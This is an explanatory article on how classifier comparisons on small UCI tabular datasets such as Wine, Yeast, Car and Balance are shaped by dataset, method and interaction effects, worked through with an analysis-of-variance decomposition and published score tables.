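# Dataset Effects and Classifier Effects in Small Tabular Benchmarks

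## UCI datasets and how classifiers are compared on them

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as tissue samples into benign or malignant, or wines by grape variety. Researchers who propose a new classification method usually argue for it by comparing it with older methods on public datasets. For tabular data, many papers use a few small datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository at the University of California, Irvine. Typical choices include Wine, Yeast, Rice, Car, Cancer and Balance.

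Scores on such a collection usually differ far more between datasets than between methods. Almost any sensible method does well on Wine, and almost none does well on Yeast. This is mostly not a problem for comparing two methods, because a hard dataset lowers both scores and the shared difficulty cancels out of the difference between them. Comparison becomes harder when that difference changes from one dataset to another, for example, if one method leads by three points on Car and trails by three on Balance. Distinguishing the two cases requires some knowledge of how the scores arise and what the six tables contain.

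### The repository

David Aha started the UCI archive in 1987 as a PhD student at Irvine. He wanted researchers in supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers) to be able to share datasets and their descriptions, and he waited to publicize the archive until it had at least 25 datasets, according to the UCI School of Information and Computer Sciences' *UCI Machine Learning Repository to Receive $1.8 Million Upgrade* (2019). Aha's March 1990 overview, the *UCI Repository Of Machine Learning Databases*, lists 48 databases. By 2019 there were 469, and researchers had cited the repository more than 38,000 times since 1998. The repository now has 690, according to its page *Welcome to the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository*.

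The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *About* gives the collection's purpose as "the empirical analysis of machine learning algorithms", so the datasets are primarily test material. Some came from real scientific or medical work, but nobody needs a program to classify the rows in Car or Balance, because the answer for every possible row is already known.

### From a table to a score

Each row of a dataset is one case, such as a grain of rice. One column holds the class, and the other columns hold features, which are the measurements or categories a classifier uses to predict the class. A method is a learning algorithm together with its settings. It uses training rows, whose classes are known, to produce a rule for predicting the class of other rows.

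Accuracy is the share of test rows for which the prediction is right:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{correctly predicted test rows}}{\text{all test rows}}$$

Accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. The usual one is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. It is 70% on Car, so a classifier with 72% accuracy has learned very little. On Yeast it is 31%, so 57% accuracy is a large improvement.

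Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a prediction was, so two classifiers can rank differently when confidence is scored. Cooper, Webb and Schmidt (2025), in *Efficient Parameter Estimation for Bayesian Network Classifiers using Hierarchical Linear Smoothing*, tested classifiers that predict from linked tables of conditional probabilities on 50 UCI datasets. One version made fewer errors than a random forest on 20 datasets, more on 26, and the same number on four. On log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions, the same version did better than the random forest on 35 datasets and worse on 15.

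Six kinds of method come up again and again in these comparisons:

- *Nearest neighbours* gives a new row the most common class among the training rows most similar to it.
- A *decision tree* puts a row through a series of questions about single features, then predicts the most common class among the training rows that gave the same answers.
- A *random forest* grows many decision trees, each on a random part of the data and features, and combines their votes.
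- *Gradient-boosted trees* add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.
- *Logistic regression* computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and turns the sums into probabilities.
- A *tabular foundation model* is a neural network pretrained on many tables that predicts on a new table without further training.

Researchers split each dataset, train the classifier on one part and test it on the other, because a classifier can score well on its training rows without classifying new rows well. For example, a nearest-neighbour method that looks up the single most similar row scores 100% on its training rows, because it finds each row itself (unless two identical rows have different classes).

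Results from a single split can depend heavily on which rows fall in the test set, so most studies use several splits. Luck, Pallet and Damon (2017), in *Rule-Mining based classification*, compared their rule-based method with standard ones on five real datasets, including Wine, Cancer and Balance. They split each dataset at random five times, with 70% of the rows for training and 30% for testing, and kept the class percentages the same in both parts. They chose each method's settings by further splitting only the training part. Choosing settings by their test score would let information from the test rows leak into training.

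The other common procedure is cross-validation. The researcher divides the rows into, say, ten folds of nearly equal size, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until each fold has been the test set once. The score is the average over the folds. With one row per fold, this is called leave-one-out testing. Cooper and colleagues used ten folds and warned that results on some datasets varied greatly from fold to fold.

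A study's results form a table of scores, with one row per dataset and one column per method. Papers usually summarize the table by giving each method's average score or number of wins. A more careful analysis splits the variation in scores into parts due to the dataset, the method and the pairing of the two.

### The six datasets

The majority baselines below follow from the class counts. The last two columns are based on a hypothetical test set of 20% of the rows.

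| Dataset | Rows | Features | Classes | Majority baseline | Test rows (20%) | One error, in points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 178 | 13 | 3 | 39.9% | 36 | 2.8 |
| Yeast | 1,484 | 8 | 10 | 31.2% | 297 | 0.3 |
| Rice | 3,810 | 7 | 2 | 57.2% | 762 | 0.1 |
| Car | 1,728 | 6 | 4 | 70.0% | 346 | 0.3 |
| Cancer | 569 | 30 | 2 | 62.7% | 114 | 0.9 |
| Balance | 625 | 4 | 3 | 46.1% | 125 | 0.8 |

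**Wine** holds chemical analyses of wines from one region of Italy, and the task is to tell which of three grape cultivars each wine came from. It has 13 features, including alcohol, malic acid, magnesium and color intensity, out of an original set of about 30. In a note in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Wine* (1991), the contributor reports having lost the list of the others and describes the data as good for a first test of a new classifier but "not very challenging". The classes have 71, 59 and 48 rows, according to *A Survey on Small Sample Imbalance Problem* (Zhao, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The dataset's documentation, reproduced in *wine* (2021), a help page for an R package, describes the three classes as separable. One early method, regularized discriminant analysis, classified every row correctly in leave-one-out testing.

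The task in **Yeast** is to predict where in the cell a protein ends up. According to the UCI repository's *Yeast* (1996), the features are mostly scores from earlier biological prediction rules, such as rules for recognizing the signal sequences that direct a protein to its destination. Of the eight features, one has only two distinct values and another only three across all 1,484 rows, according to OpenML, a public platform for sharing datasets and results. The ten classes are very unequal in size. Zhao and colleagues give their sizes as 463, 429, 244, 163, 51, 44, 35, 30, 20 and 5. With ten-fold cross-validation, at least half the folds contain no example of the smallest class.

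**Rice** comes from photographs of 3,810 grains of two varieties certified in Turkey, 2,180 of them Osmancik and 1,630 Cammeo. Software measured seven properties of each grain's outline, including area, perimeter and the lengths of the long and short axes. These properties overlap a good deal. Eccentricity, for instance, follows from the two axis lengths, so the seven columns hold fewer than seven separate pieces of information. The UCI repository's *Rice (Cammeo and Osmancik)* (2019) describes both varieties in almost the same words (wide, long, glassy and dull), so they have to be told apart by the measurements.

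**Car** lists the verdicts of a small model of how a buyer might judge a car, and contains no data about actual cars. Marko Bohanec and Vladislav Rajkovič built the model to demonstrate a decision-support system called DEX. The UCI repository's *Car Evaluation* (1997) gives the six features: purchase price, maintenance cost, doors, passenger capacity, luggage space and safety. The model first combines these into intermediate grades for price, comfort and technical quality, which the dataset leaves out. *Car Dataset* (Bohanec, 1997) prints the complete rule tables, so anyone can follow a verdict by hand. For example, a car with a medium purchase price, low maintenance cost, four doors, four seats, a medium trunk and high safety is graded low on price, good on comfort and very good on technical quality, and the verdict is "very good". If its safety were low instead, its technical quality would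 drop to poor and the car would be unacceptable at any price.

The 1,728 rows (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3) cover every combination of feature values exactly once. Of these, 1,210 are unacceptable, 384 acceptable, 69 good and 65 very good.

**Cancer** is short for Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic). Doctors drew cells from breast masses with a fine needle, and researchers measured the cell nuclei in digitized images. The UCI repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995) lists ten properties of each nucleus, such as radius, texture and concavity. Each image has 30 features: the mean, standard error and "worst" value (the mean of the three largest) of each property.

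*Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer (WDBC)*, the creators' own documentation (Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian, 1995), records 357 benign and 212 malignant cases. A flat boundary using all 30 features separates these cases perfectly, but that doesn't guarantee perfect predictions on new ones. The creators' best classifier used a single plane and only three of the features, and they estimated its accuracy at 97.5% from repeated ten-fold cross-validation. By November 1995, it had also correctly diagnosed 176 consecutive new patients.

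**Balance** is based on the psychologist Robert Siegler's experiments on how children reason about a balance scale. Each row gives a weight and its distance from the pivot for each side, all from 1 to 5. The rule, in Siegler's *Balance Scale* (1994), is to multiply weight by distance on each side. The scale tips toward the larger product and balances if the products are equal. The rows cover every combination, 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625. *Balance Scale Weight & Distance Database* (1994), the documentation Tim Hume donated with the data, lists 288 rows that tip left, 288 that tip right and 49 that balance. A classifier that never predicts "balanced" can still reach 92.2% accuracy.

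### Why the scores have to differ

The majority baseline, which is the accuracy from always predicting the most common class, ranges from 31% to 70% across the six datasets, so accuracy differs widely between them even when a classifier ignores the features. But the baseline is a poor guide to difficulty, since Wine has the second-lowest baseline and is one of the easiest datasets.

How fully the features determine the class matters more. In Car and Balance, an explicit rule produced every label without noise, so a method that finds the rule scores 100%. Bohanec reports that HINT, a program that breaks a complicated function into simpler ones, did this for Car by reconstructing the whole hierarchical model. The features nearly determine the class in Wine and Cancer, but not in Yeast, where OpenML lists error rates of 0.43 for a small decision tree and 0.5 for nearest neighbours, or accuracies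 of about 57% and 50%. The OpenML entry *car* (Bohanec and Zupan, 2014) lists an error rate of 0.13 for a heavily pruned tree, or 87% accuracy. Decision-tree accuracy is therefore about 30 points lower on Yeast than on Car, while the two methods differ by only about 7 points on Yeast.

Yeast's six smallest classes account for less than a third of the tree's errors. They have 185 rows between them, 12.5% of the total, so a classifier that got every one of them wrong could still reach 87.5% accuracy. The tree's error rate of 0.43 means about 638 wrong rows. At least 450 of those must come from the four large classes, which the tree evidently can't tell apart with these eight features.

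The rule-based datasets also show why a performance gap between two methods on one dataset need not hold on another. In Car, every car that seats only two is unacceptable, and so is every car with low safety. These two rules cover 960 of the 1,728 rows. Predicting "unacceptable" for those rows and "acceptable" for the rest gives 77.8% accuracy. Each rule tests a single feature, as each split in a decision tree does.

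Balance is hard for a decision tree because the class depends on comparing two products, which the tree has to approximate with many small boxes. Logistic regression can express the rule exactly if the researcher codes each weight and distance as a category instead of a number. Comparing two products is the same as comparing two sums of logarithms, and the regression can learn those logarithms as its coefficients. It loses this advantage when the inputs are plain numbers. The coding of the features can therefore change which method looks better, and the size of this effect varies between datasets.

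Car and Balance contain each possible row exactly once, so every test row is a combination absent from the training part, and there are no further cases to predict. Accuracy on these datasets therefore measures how well a method fills in the missing labels of a finite table, whereas accuracy on Cancer estimates how well a classifier would do on the next patient.

### The same name, different data

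A short dataset name can refer to more than one dataset. "Wine" may also mean Wine Quality, a set of Portuguese vinho verde samples that the repository features among its popular datasets. Cooper and colleagues used both, and list 178 rows for Wine and 4,898 for Wine Quality. "Rice" could mean the two-variety table or data from a later project by some of the same researchers. *Classification of Rice Varieties with Deep Learning Methods* (Koklu, Cinar and Taspinar, 2021) covers five other varieties.

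The breast cancer datasets are the easiest to confuse. Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original), which Wolberg (2014) describes in *OpenML dataset with id 15*, is separate from the Diagnostic set and has 699 rows, nine numeric features and some missing values. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Browse Datasets* lists a third set, from an Oncology Institute. The OpenML description of the Diagnostic set, Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic) Data Set (WDBC)* (1995), wrongly gives UCI's page for the Original set as its source.

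Researchers who study unequal classes often merge a dataset's classes into two but keep its name, so two papers can use the same rows and dataset name for different tasks. In the two-class Yeast that Zhao and colleagues list, one class has 51 rows and the other 1,433, which raises the majority baseline from 31.2% to 96.6%. A "Yeast" score of 97% in one paper may therefore be less impressive than a score of 60% in another that uses the original classes.

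Studies also differ in how they prepare the data. For their comparison of methods, Luck and colleagues cut every continuous feature into ten bins before training, and they also studied how much this step affected performance. Cooper and colleagues binned numeric features too, but used an information criterion to choose the cut points. Both groups used Wine and Cancer, so their methods could be given different features even when the rows were the same. Luck and colleagues also mark Balance as having missing values, although its documentation reports none. This may be an error in their table, or they may have used a different copy of the data. Cooper and colleagues give a UCI identification number for each of their 50 datasets. Such a number shows which table a study started from, but the task and the preparation still need to be described.

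### How coarse the scores are

A 20% test split of Wine has 36 rows, so each error lowers accuracy by 2.8 points, and the four highest possible scores are 100%, 97.2%, 94.4% and 91.7%. If a paper reports 97.2% for a new method and 94.4% for an old one on a single split, the new method classified one more wine correctly. A two-point gap can't occur with 36 test rows, but on Rice, which has 762, it means a difference of about 15 grains.

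Cross-validation reduces this problem because it tests every row, so one error among all 178 wines changes the overall score by only 0.6 points. Scores on individual folds are coarser still, though, because each of ten Wine folds has 17 or 18 rows and a single error changes the fold's score by more than five points. Some of the variation between folds that Cooper and colleagues warn about must come from this coarseness alone.

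Coarse scores on small datasets still affect an average over datasets. A plain average over the six, with one 20% test split each, gives every dataset equal weight regardless of its number of rows. One misclassified wine therefore lowers a method's average by almost half a percentage point, as much as 21 misclassified grains of rice.

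## Separating dataset, method and interaction effects

A two-way analysis of variance splits each score in a table into a part due to the dataset, a part due to the method, and a remainder. *TABRELIBENCH* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied it to tabular foundation models in the following form.

### The two-way model

Take a complete score table with $D$ datasets and $M$ methods, and let $A_{dm}$ be the score of method $m$ on dataset $d$. Then

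$$A_{dm} = \mu + a_d + b_m + c_{dm}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all scores. The dataset effect $a_d$ is the average score on dataset $d$ minus $\mu$, and the method effect $b_m$ is the average score of method $m$ minus $\mu$. The interaction $c_{dm}$ is what remains of the score of method $m$ on dataset $d$ after subtracting $\mu$, $a_d$ and $b_m$. Suppose the overall average is 80, the average on Yeast is 58, and a decision tree averages 81. The effects are −22 and +1, so the predicted score for the tree on Yeast is 59. If the tree actually scores 56, the interaction is −3.

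The model requires no assumption about how scores arise, because the interaction includes everything the two effects don't account for. By definition, the dataset effects and the method effects each sum to zero, and the interactions sum to zero along every row and column.

To measure how much each part contributes, take every score's deviation from $\mu$, square it, and add up the squares. Each deviation is $a_d + b_m + c_{dm}$, so squaring it also produces cross terms such as $2a_db_m$. These vanish in the sum. For example, $\sum_{d,m} a_d b_m = (\sum_d a_d)(\sum_m b_m) = 0$, and $\sum_{d,m} a_d c_{dm} = \sum_d a_d \sum_m c_{dm} = 0$ because each row of interactions sums to zero. What is left is one sum of squares for each part:

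- Dataset: $M \sum_d a_d^2$
- Method: $D \sum_m b_m^2$
- Interaction: $\sum_{d,m} c_{dm}^2$

Each $a_d^2$ appears $M$ times in the total, once per method, and each $b_m^2$ appears $D$ times, once per dataset. Dividing the dataset, method and interaction sums of squares by the total sum of squared deviations gives their shares, which add up to 100%.

### Why shared difficulty cancels

Now subtract the score of method 2 from the score of method 1 on the same dataset:

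$$A_{d1} - A_{d2} = (b_1 - b_2) + (c_{d1} - c_{d2})$$

Both $\mu$ and $a_d$ appear in each method's score on a dataset, so they cancel in the gap between two methods. If Yeast became 20 points harder for every method, the dataset share would change a lot, but the gaps between methods would stay the same. Averaging the gaps over all datasets leaves $b_1 - b_2$, because each method's interactions sum to zero.

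With only two methods, the method and interaction sums of squares depend only on the gaps between the two methods' scores. Let $g_d$ be the gap on dataset $d$ and $\bar g$ the mean gap over the $D$ datasets. The method sum of squares, $D\bar g^2/2$, measures the size of the mean gap. The interaction sum of squares, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_d (g_d - \bar g)^2$, measures how much the gap varies across datasets. The dataset sum of squares contains no information about the gaps.

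The cancellation fails if the methods have scores on different datasets. Sajid, Tanveer and Suganthan (2024), in *Ensemble Deep Random Vector Functional Link Neural Network*, compared neural networks whose hidden-layer weights are random and fixed, so training fits only the output weights. One older network, edEGERVFL, has scores on 19 small datasets but none on nine larger ones, and averages 80.9%. One of the new networks, edRVFL-FIS-C, averages 81.7% on the same 19 datasets but 78.7% over all 28, because scores on the larger datasets are lower. Comparing 80.9% with 78.7% would wrongly put edEGERVFL ahead. One of Cooper and colleagues' methods ran on only 42 of their 50 datasets, so they computed every method's mean rank on those 42.

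### Two invented tables

The scores below are invented. In both tables, method 1 leads method 2 by two points on average.

| Dataset | A: method 1 | A: method 2 | A: gap | B: method 1 | B: method 2 | B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98 | 96 | +2 | 98 | 96 | +2 |
| Medium | 80 | 78 | +2 | 77 | 81 | −4 |
| Hard | 60 | 58 | +2 | 63 | 55 | +8 |
| Mean | 79.3 | 77.3 | +2 | 79.3 | 77.3 | +2 |

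The dataset averages are 97, 79 and 59 in both tables, and the overall average is 78.33. The dataset effects are +18.67, +0.67 and −19.33, so their sum of squares is 2 × (18.67² + 0.67² + 19.33²) = 1,445.3. The method effects are +1 and −1, so their sum of squares is 3 × (1² + 1²) = 6.

In table A, the dataset and method effects together reproduce every score exactly, so the interaction is zero. In table B, they predict 80 and 78 on the medium dataset, but the methods score 77 and 81, so the interactions there are −3 and +3. The interactions are +3 and −3 on the hard dataset and zero on the easy one. The interaction sum of squares is therefore 4 × 3² = 36.

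| Part | A: sum of squares | A: share | B: sum of squares | B: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 1,445.3 | 99.6% | 1,445.3 | 97.2% |
| Method | 6.0 | 0.4% | 6.0 | 0.4% |
| Interaction | 0.0 | 0.0% | 36.0 | 2.4% |
| Total | 1,451.3 | 100% | 1,487.3 | 100% |

Datasets account for more of the variation in table A than in table B, yet only A has a consistent winner. The dataset share is a poor warning that the better method varies by dataset, because it barely changes with the size of the interaction. In B, the interaction sum of squares is six times that of the method effect, and method 1's lead ranges from −4 to +8, but the two effects together make up only 2.4% of the total sum of squares.

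Squaring also makes the imbalance look more extreme than it is. The dataset sum of squares in table A is 241 times the method sum of squares, but the standard deviation is 15.5 points for the dataset effects and 1 point for the method effects.

### Balance, Car and Yeast

Real score tables can be split the same way. Sajid and colleagues report accuracies for three of the six UCI datasets. Balance is in their table for datasets of up to 1,000 rows, and Car and Yeast are in their table for larger ones. They also tested a Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, but it is probably not the Cancer dataset described earlier, because its label matches the one that *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* (Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues, 2014) uses for the 699-row Original set.

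The arithmetic needs only four of the ten methods. RVFL is the basic random network with one hidden layer. edRVFL stacks several hidden layers and combines the predictions made from each. edRVFL-FIS-C, the new method, adds fuzzy rules (if-then rules that can apply to a degree) to edRVFL. Fuzzy BLS is an older competing method that also uses fuzzy rules. Accuracies are in percent, rounded to one decimal.

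| Dataset | RVFL | edRVFL | Fuzzy BLS | edRVFL-FIS-C | Mean | Dataset effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 98.2 | 95.4 | 98.4 | 98.9 | 97.7 | +22.3 |
| Car | 71.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 70.0 | 71.2 | −4.2 |
| Yeast | 56.7 | 58.0 | 56.2 | 58.3 | 57.3 | −18.1 |
| Mean | 75.5 | 74.5 | 75.9 | 75.7 | 75.4 | |
| Method effect | +0.1 | −0.9 | +0.5 | +0.3 | | |

Subtracting the overall mean, the dataset effect and the method effect from a score leaves the interaction. For Fuzzy BLS on Yeast, the interaction is 56.2 − 75.4 + 18.1 − 0.5 = −1.6.

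| Interaction | RVFL | edRVFL | Fuzzy BLS | edRVFL-FIS-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | +0.4 | −1.4 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| Car | +0.3 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Yeast | −0.7 | +1.6 | −1.6 | +0.7 |

With unrounded effects, the sums of squares are:

- Dataset: 4 × (22.325² + 4.225² + 18.1²) = 3,375.5, or 99.5% of the total
- Method: 3 × (0.067² + 0.933² + 0.533² + 0.333²) = 3.8, or 0.1%
- Interaction: the twelve squared interactions add up to 13.7, or 0.4%

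The dataset share is almost the same as in invented table A, but the comparison looks more like table B. The interaction is 3.6 times the method effect. Fuzzy BLS has the highest average, but it is best only on Car and comes last on Yeast. The new method is best on Balance and Yeast.

On Car, edRVFL and edRVFL-FIS-C both scored 70.01%, as did two of the six methods left out here. The majority baseline is 70.02%, so these four networks apparently learned to classify nearly every car as unacceptable. Car's effect of −4.2 therefore mostly reflects the failure of these networks on it.

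### What changes the shares

A dataset effect depends on the methods used to measure it, and changing the methods can even reverse which of two datasets looks harder. *An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms* (2019) reports test accuracies for five tree learners, each run ten times, on Balance, Car and a breast cancer dataset. The three learners with the best averages reach about 80% on Balance and 96.5% on Car, whereas the four random networks average 98% on Balance and 71% on Car.

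The same table also shows how much the shares depend on which methods are compared. With the three best tree learners, the split is 98.2% dataset, 1.1% method and 0.6% interaction. Adding the other two, which score 87.6% and 70.2% on Car, changes the split on the same datasets to 53% dataset, 19% method and 27% interaction. Zhao and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind when they added five classical methods to a comparison of tabular foundation models. The method and interaction shares both grew on their regression datasets. A large dataset share therefore partly reflects how similar the methods are.

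Pinheiro, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning*, tested 14 algorithms with 12 scaling methods on 16 datasets, including Cancer, Rice and Wine. Scaling had little effect on random forests and gradient-boosted trees but strongly affected logistic regression and several neural networks. A study that leaves features unscaled can therefore create a method effect, or an interaction on datasets whose features have very unequal ranges.

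The choice of datasets can matter just as much. *Decision-Path Patterns as Tree Reliability Signals* (2026) compares five ways of combining the votes of one random forest. On a two-class version of Wine, a two-class version of Yeast and the Original Wisconsin breast cancer data, all five score between 96.6% and 98.6%, and the dataset share is about 77%. Adding a fourth dataset from the same study, the 286-row breast cancer set on which they score around 71%, raises the dataset share to 99.8%. One hard dataset is therefore enough to make datasets "dominate", even though it provides almost no information about how the five methods compare.

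How hard a dataset appears depends on the performance measure. On that two-class Yeast, the five accuracies are within 0.1 points of each other and close to the majority baseline, while minority recall, the share of the smaller class that a method finds, ranges from 10.9% to 14.4%. The dataset is among the easiest in the study by accuracy but among the hardest by minority recall. The gap between datasets can also widen under another measure. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) lists one method's accuracy as 98.3% on Wine and 58.5% on Yeast, a gap of about 40 points. The method's Matthews correlation coefficients, which would be 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for predictions unrelated to the true class, are 0.97 and 0.46, a gap of 0.51.

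Many studies compare methods by rank. With $M$ methods, the average rank on every dataset is $(M+1)/2$, so the dataset effect is zero by construction. Ranking the four networks on Balance, Car and Yeast gives shares of 0% for the dataset, 20% for the method and 80% for the interaction. The zero share is no more informative than the 99.5% dataset share for accuracy. Ranking also discards the size of a lead, which changes the winner here. edRVFL-FIS-C has the best mean rank (1.83, against 2.33 for Fuzzy BLS), but Fuzzy BLS has the higher mean accuracy because of its 3.2-point lead on Car.

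Dividing each score by the best score on that dataset preserves some information about the size of the differences between methods. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues reported results this way for 179 classifiers on 121 datasets, and their best random forest reached 94.1% of the maximum accuracy on average. For the four networks, dividing by the best of the four scores on each dataset reduces the dataset share from 99.5% to 15%, leaving 11% for the method and 74% for the interaction, although the order of the methods on each dataset stays the same.

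Some interaction arises only from the choice of scale. Suppose one method always makes 20% fewer errors than another. Its lead is 0.8 points on a dataset where the other method's error rate is 4%, and 8 points where that rate is 40%. This counts as interaction in the two-way model, but on a logarithmic scale of error rates the gap is constant and the interaction disappears. No such rescaling can remove the interaction in invented table B, because the order of the two methods reverses there.

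### Interaction and split noise

The score in each cell also depends partly on luck. A method may do well on the particular rows in the test set, or its random starting point may suit the data. If the table has only one score per cell, this luck is counted as part of the interaction, and the two cannot be separated using the table alone.

If the luck in different cells and splits is independent, then on average

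$$\frac{\sum_{d,m} c_{dm}^2}{(D-1)(M-1)} = \sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{R}$$

where $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of the real interaction, $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the luck in a single split, and $R$ is the number of splits behind each score. More splits reduce the second term. But to estimate it, one needs the scores from individual splits, or at least their spread, and many papers print only averages.

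Standard deviations are available for the tree learners. On Car, the best of the five scored 96.7% with a standard deviation of 2.7 points over ten runs, and the worst scored 70.2% with a standard deviation of 1.9. The same two learners are only 1.3 points apart on the breast cancer data. Split noise can't plausibly explain a lead that grows from 1.3 points to more than 26. On Balance, the second- and third-best learners scored 79.6% (standard deviation 2.1 points) and 79.0%, so their order could easily be luck.

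Zhao and colleagues checked the interactions differently, by computing the table of interactions separately for each of five splits and measuring how well the tables correlated. Pure noise would give correlations near zero. The interactions were more repeatable for measures of prediction quality than for coverage errors, which are the gaps between the intended and actual shares of true values that fall within a model's stated ranges.

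It helps to give every method the same splits, as both that study and Fernández-Delgado and colleagues did. A test set with unusually easy rows then raises every method's score, and this shared increase cancels when the methods are compared, just as the dataset effect does. If each method had separate splits, differences in how easy the test rows were would affect the differences between their scores.

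Noise also inflates the method share, especially in small tables. A common correction is omega squared, which appears in *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026). It can be written as

$$\omega^2 = \frac{S - kv}{T + v}$$

with negative results counted as zero. $S$ is the effect's sum of squares, $T$ is the total sum of squares, and $k$ is the number of values in the effect that can vary freely (three for four methods, because they must sum to zero). $v$ is the error sum of squares divided by its own number of free values. With one score per cell, the interaction has to serve as the error. For the four networks, $v$ is 13.7/6 = 2.3, and the numerator for the method effect is 3.8 − 3 × 2.3, which is negative. The corrected method share is zero. In other words, the differences between the four averages are smaller than the interaction alone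 would typically produce among equally good methods. The pathology study reused the same slides across settings, which breaks the independence that significance tests need, so it used omega squared only to compare the size of different factors.

Some papers report partial effect sizes, which compare each factor only with the error and leave the other factors out of the total, so they need not add up to 100%. In an outlier-detection experiment in *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* (2020), the partial effect sizes are 0.62 for the dataset, 0.54 for the way of generating training outliers and 0.01 for the classifier.

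### Three meanings of "datasets dominate"

The claim that datasets dominate methods can mean that scores vary more between datasets than between methods, that the best method varies from dataset to dataset, or that the overall winner depends on which datasets are in the collection. The examples above show that one of these can be true while another is false.

| | Invented table A | Invented table B | Four random networks | Five tree learners |
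|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset share | 99.6% | 97.2% | 99.5% | 53% |
| Interaction share | 0% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 27% |
| Does the best method vary by dataset? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can removing one dataset change the highest average? | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Scores vary more between datasets than between methods in all four cases, so this pattern doesn't distinguish reliable comparisons from fragile ones. The interaction share isn't enough to distinguish them either. It is largest for the tree learners, yet one of them is the most accurate on all three datasets, by widely varying margins. Among the random networks, an interaction share of 0.4% is enough to change the winner because their averages are so close.

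If one method is best on every dataset, it has the highest average in any collection drawn from them. The winner can therefore depend on the collection only if the best method varies by dataset. Even when it does vary, a method that leads by five points on most datasets and trails by one on a few will still win on almost any collection of reasonable size.

In table B, removing the hard dataset puts method 2 ahead, 88.5 to 87.5. Among the networks, removing Car moves edRVFL-FIS-C from second place to first, with an average of 78.6%, and Fuzzy BLS from first to third. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues warned that a classifier with a good average on a few datasets may do much worse when the collection grows. Fuzzy BLS, for example, has the best average of the four networks on Balance, Car and Yeast, but the lowest of all ten methods on the nine larger datasets that Sajid and colleagues used,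 which include Car and Yeast. edRVFL-FIS-C has the highest average on those nine.

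## Experiments that run every method on every dataset

Shares computed from three datasets depend heavily on which three they are. Larger score tables, in which every method has run on nearly every dataset, give more stable results, and researchers have produced them since the early 1990s. In a table of 179 classifiers and 121 datasets, the average accuracies of eight leading methods are within about one point of each other, while a typical leader's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 16 points across datasets. But two of those eight differ by almost four points on an average dataset, and which one scores higher varies by dataset.

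### One-rule classifiers

In *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, Holte (1993) tested how accurate a classifier can be when it uses only one feature. On most of the datasets, the best single-feature rule was as accurate as the rules that most machine learning systems produced.

The method, known as 1R, builds one rule for each feature, after cutting numeric features into ranges. For a new row, each rule predicts the most common class among the training rows with the same value of that feature. 1R keeps the rule with the fewest training errors.

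Balance makes a convenient example, because the counts follow from its multiplication rule. Here is what 1R does with the left weight when all 625 rows serve as training data:

| Left weight | Tips left | Balances | Tips right | 1R predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 10 | 98 | right |
| 2 | 43 | 11 | 71 | right |
| 3 | 63 | 9 | 53 | left |
| 4 | 77 | 10 | 38 | left |
| 5 | 88 | 9 | 28 | left |

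The rule gets 98 + 71 + 63 + 77 + 88 = 397 rows right, or 63.5%. Rules based on the other three features score the same, since weight and distance play the same role on both sides. This accuracy is 17 points above the majority baseline, but a method that finds the multiplication rule scores 100%.

*In Defense of C4.5* replies to Holte's comparison of 1R with C4.5, a widely used program for growing full decision trees. It accepts that C4.5's lead was small in absolute terms but argues that it was still significant. A small lead can be significant because even a one-point lead, if it appears on nearly every dataset, is good evidence of a better method.

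C4.5's lead over 1R was larger on a wider collection of datasets. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues included two versions of 1R among their 179 classifiers, and both averaged 63.3% accuracy. Two versions of J48, a reimplementation of C4.5, averaged 76.2% and 76.4%, and the majority baseline averaged 49.2%. Holte's result therefore seems to reflect the datasets in common use in 1993 as much as the power of simple rules.

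### 179 classifiers on 121 datasets

Fernández-Delgado and colleagues wanted a collection large enough that their conclusions wouldn't depend on it. They started from the 165 classification datasets that UCI listed in March 2013 and dropped 57, mostly because of their size or file format. They then added four of their own on fish eggs. Some datasets have more than one class column and so provide several tasks, which brought the total to 121. The collection includes Wine, Yeast, Car, Balance and Cancer. (Rice joined the repository later.)

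The classifiers came from 17 families, and the full table has 21,659 cells. A random forest had the best mean rank of any classifier. Support vector machines ranked second among the families. A support vector machine separates classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, and it can make that boundary curved by transforming the features.

| | Random forest | Support vector machine |
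|---|---|---|
| Mean rank among 179 | 32.9 | 36.8 |
| Mean accuracy | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| Standard deviation across datasets | 16.3 points | 16.2 points |
| Datasets with the highest accuracy of all | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| Datasets with at least 95% of the highest accuracy | 71.1% | 70.2% |

Most of the 16 points comes from difficulty that the two methods share, so the 0.2-point gap should be compared with how much the gap itself varies between datasets. In the original count, the random forest was ahead on 56 datasets, behind on 55 and tied on 10, so the data give no reason to prefer either method.

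A neural network called a kernel extreme learning machine had the highest accuracy most often, on 13.2% of the datasets. But it reached at least 95% of the highest accuracy on only 60.3% of them, about ten percentage points fewer than the random forest. Someone who has to choose one method for many unknown datasets might reasonably prefer the random forest.

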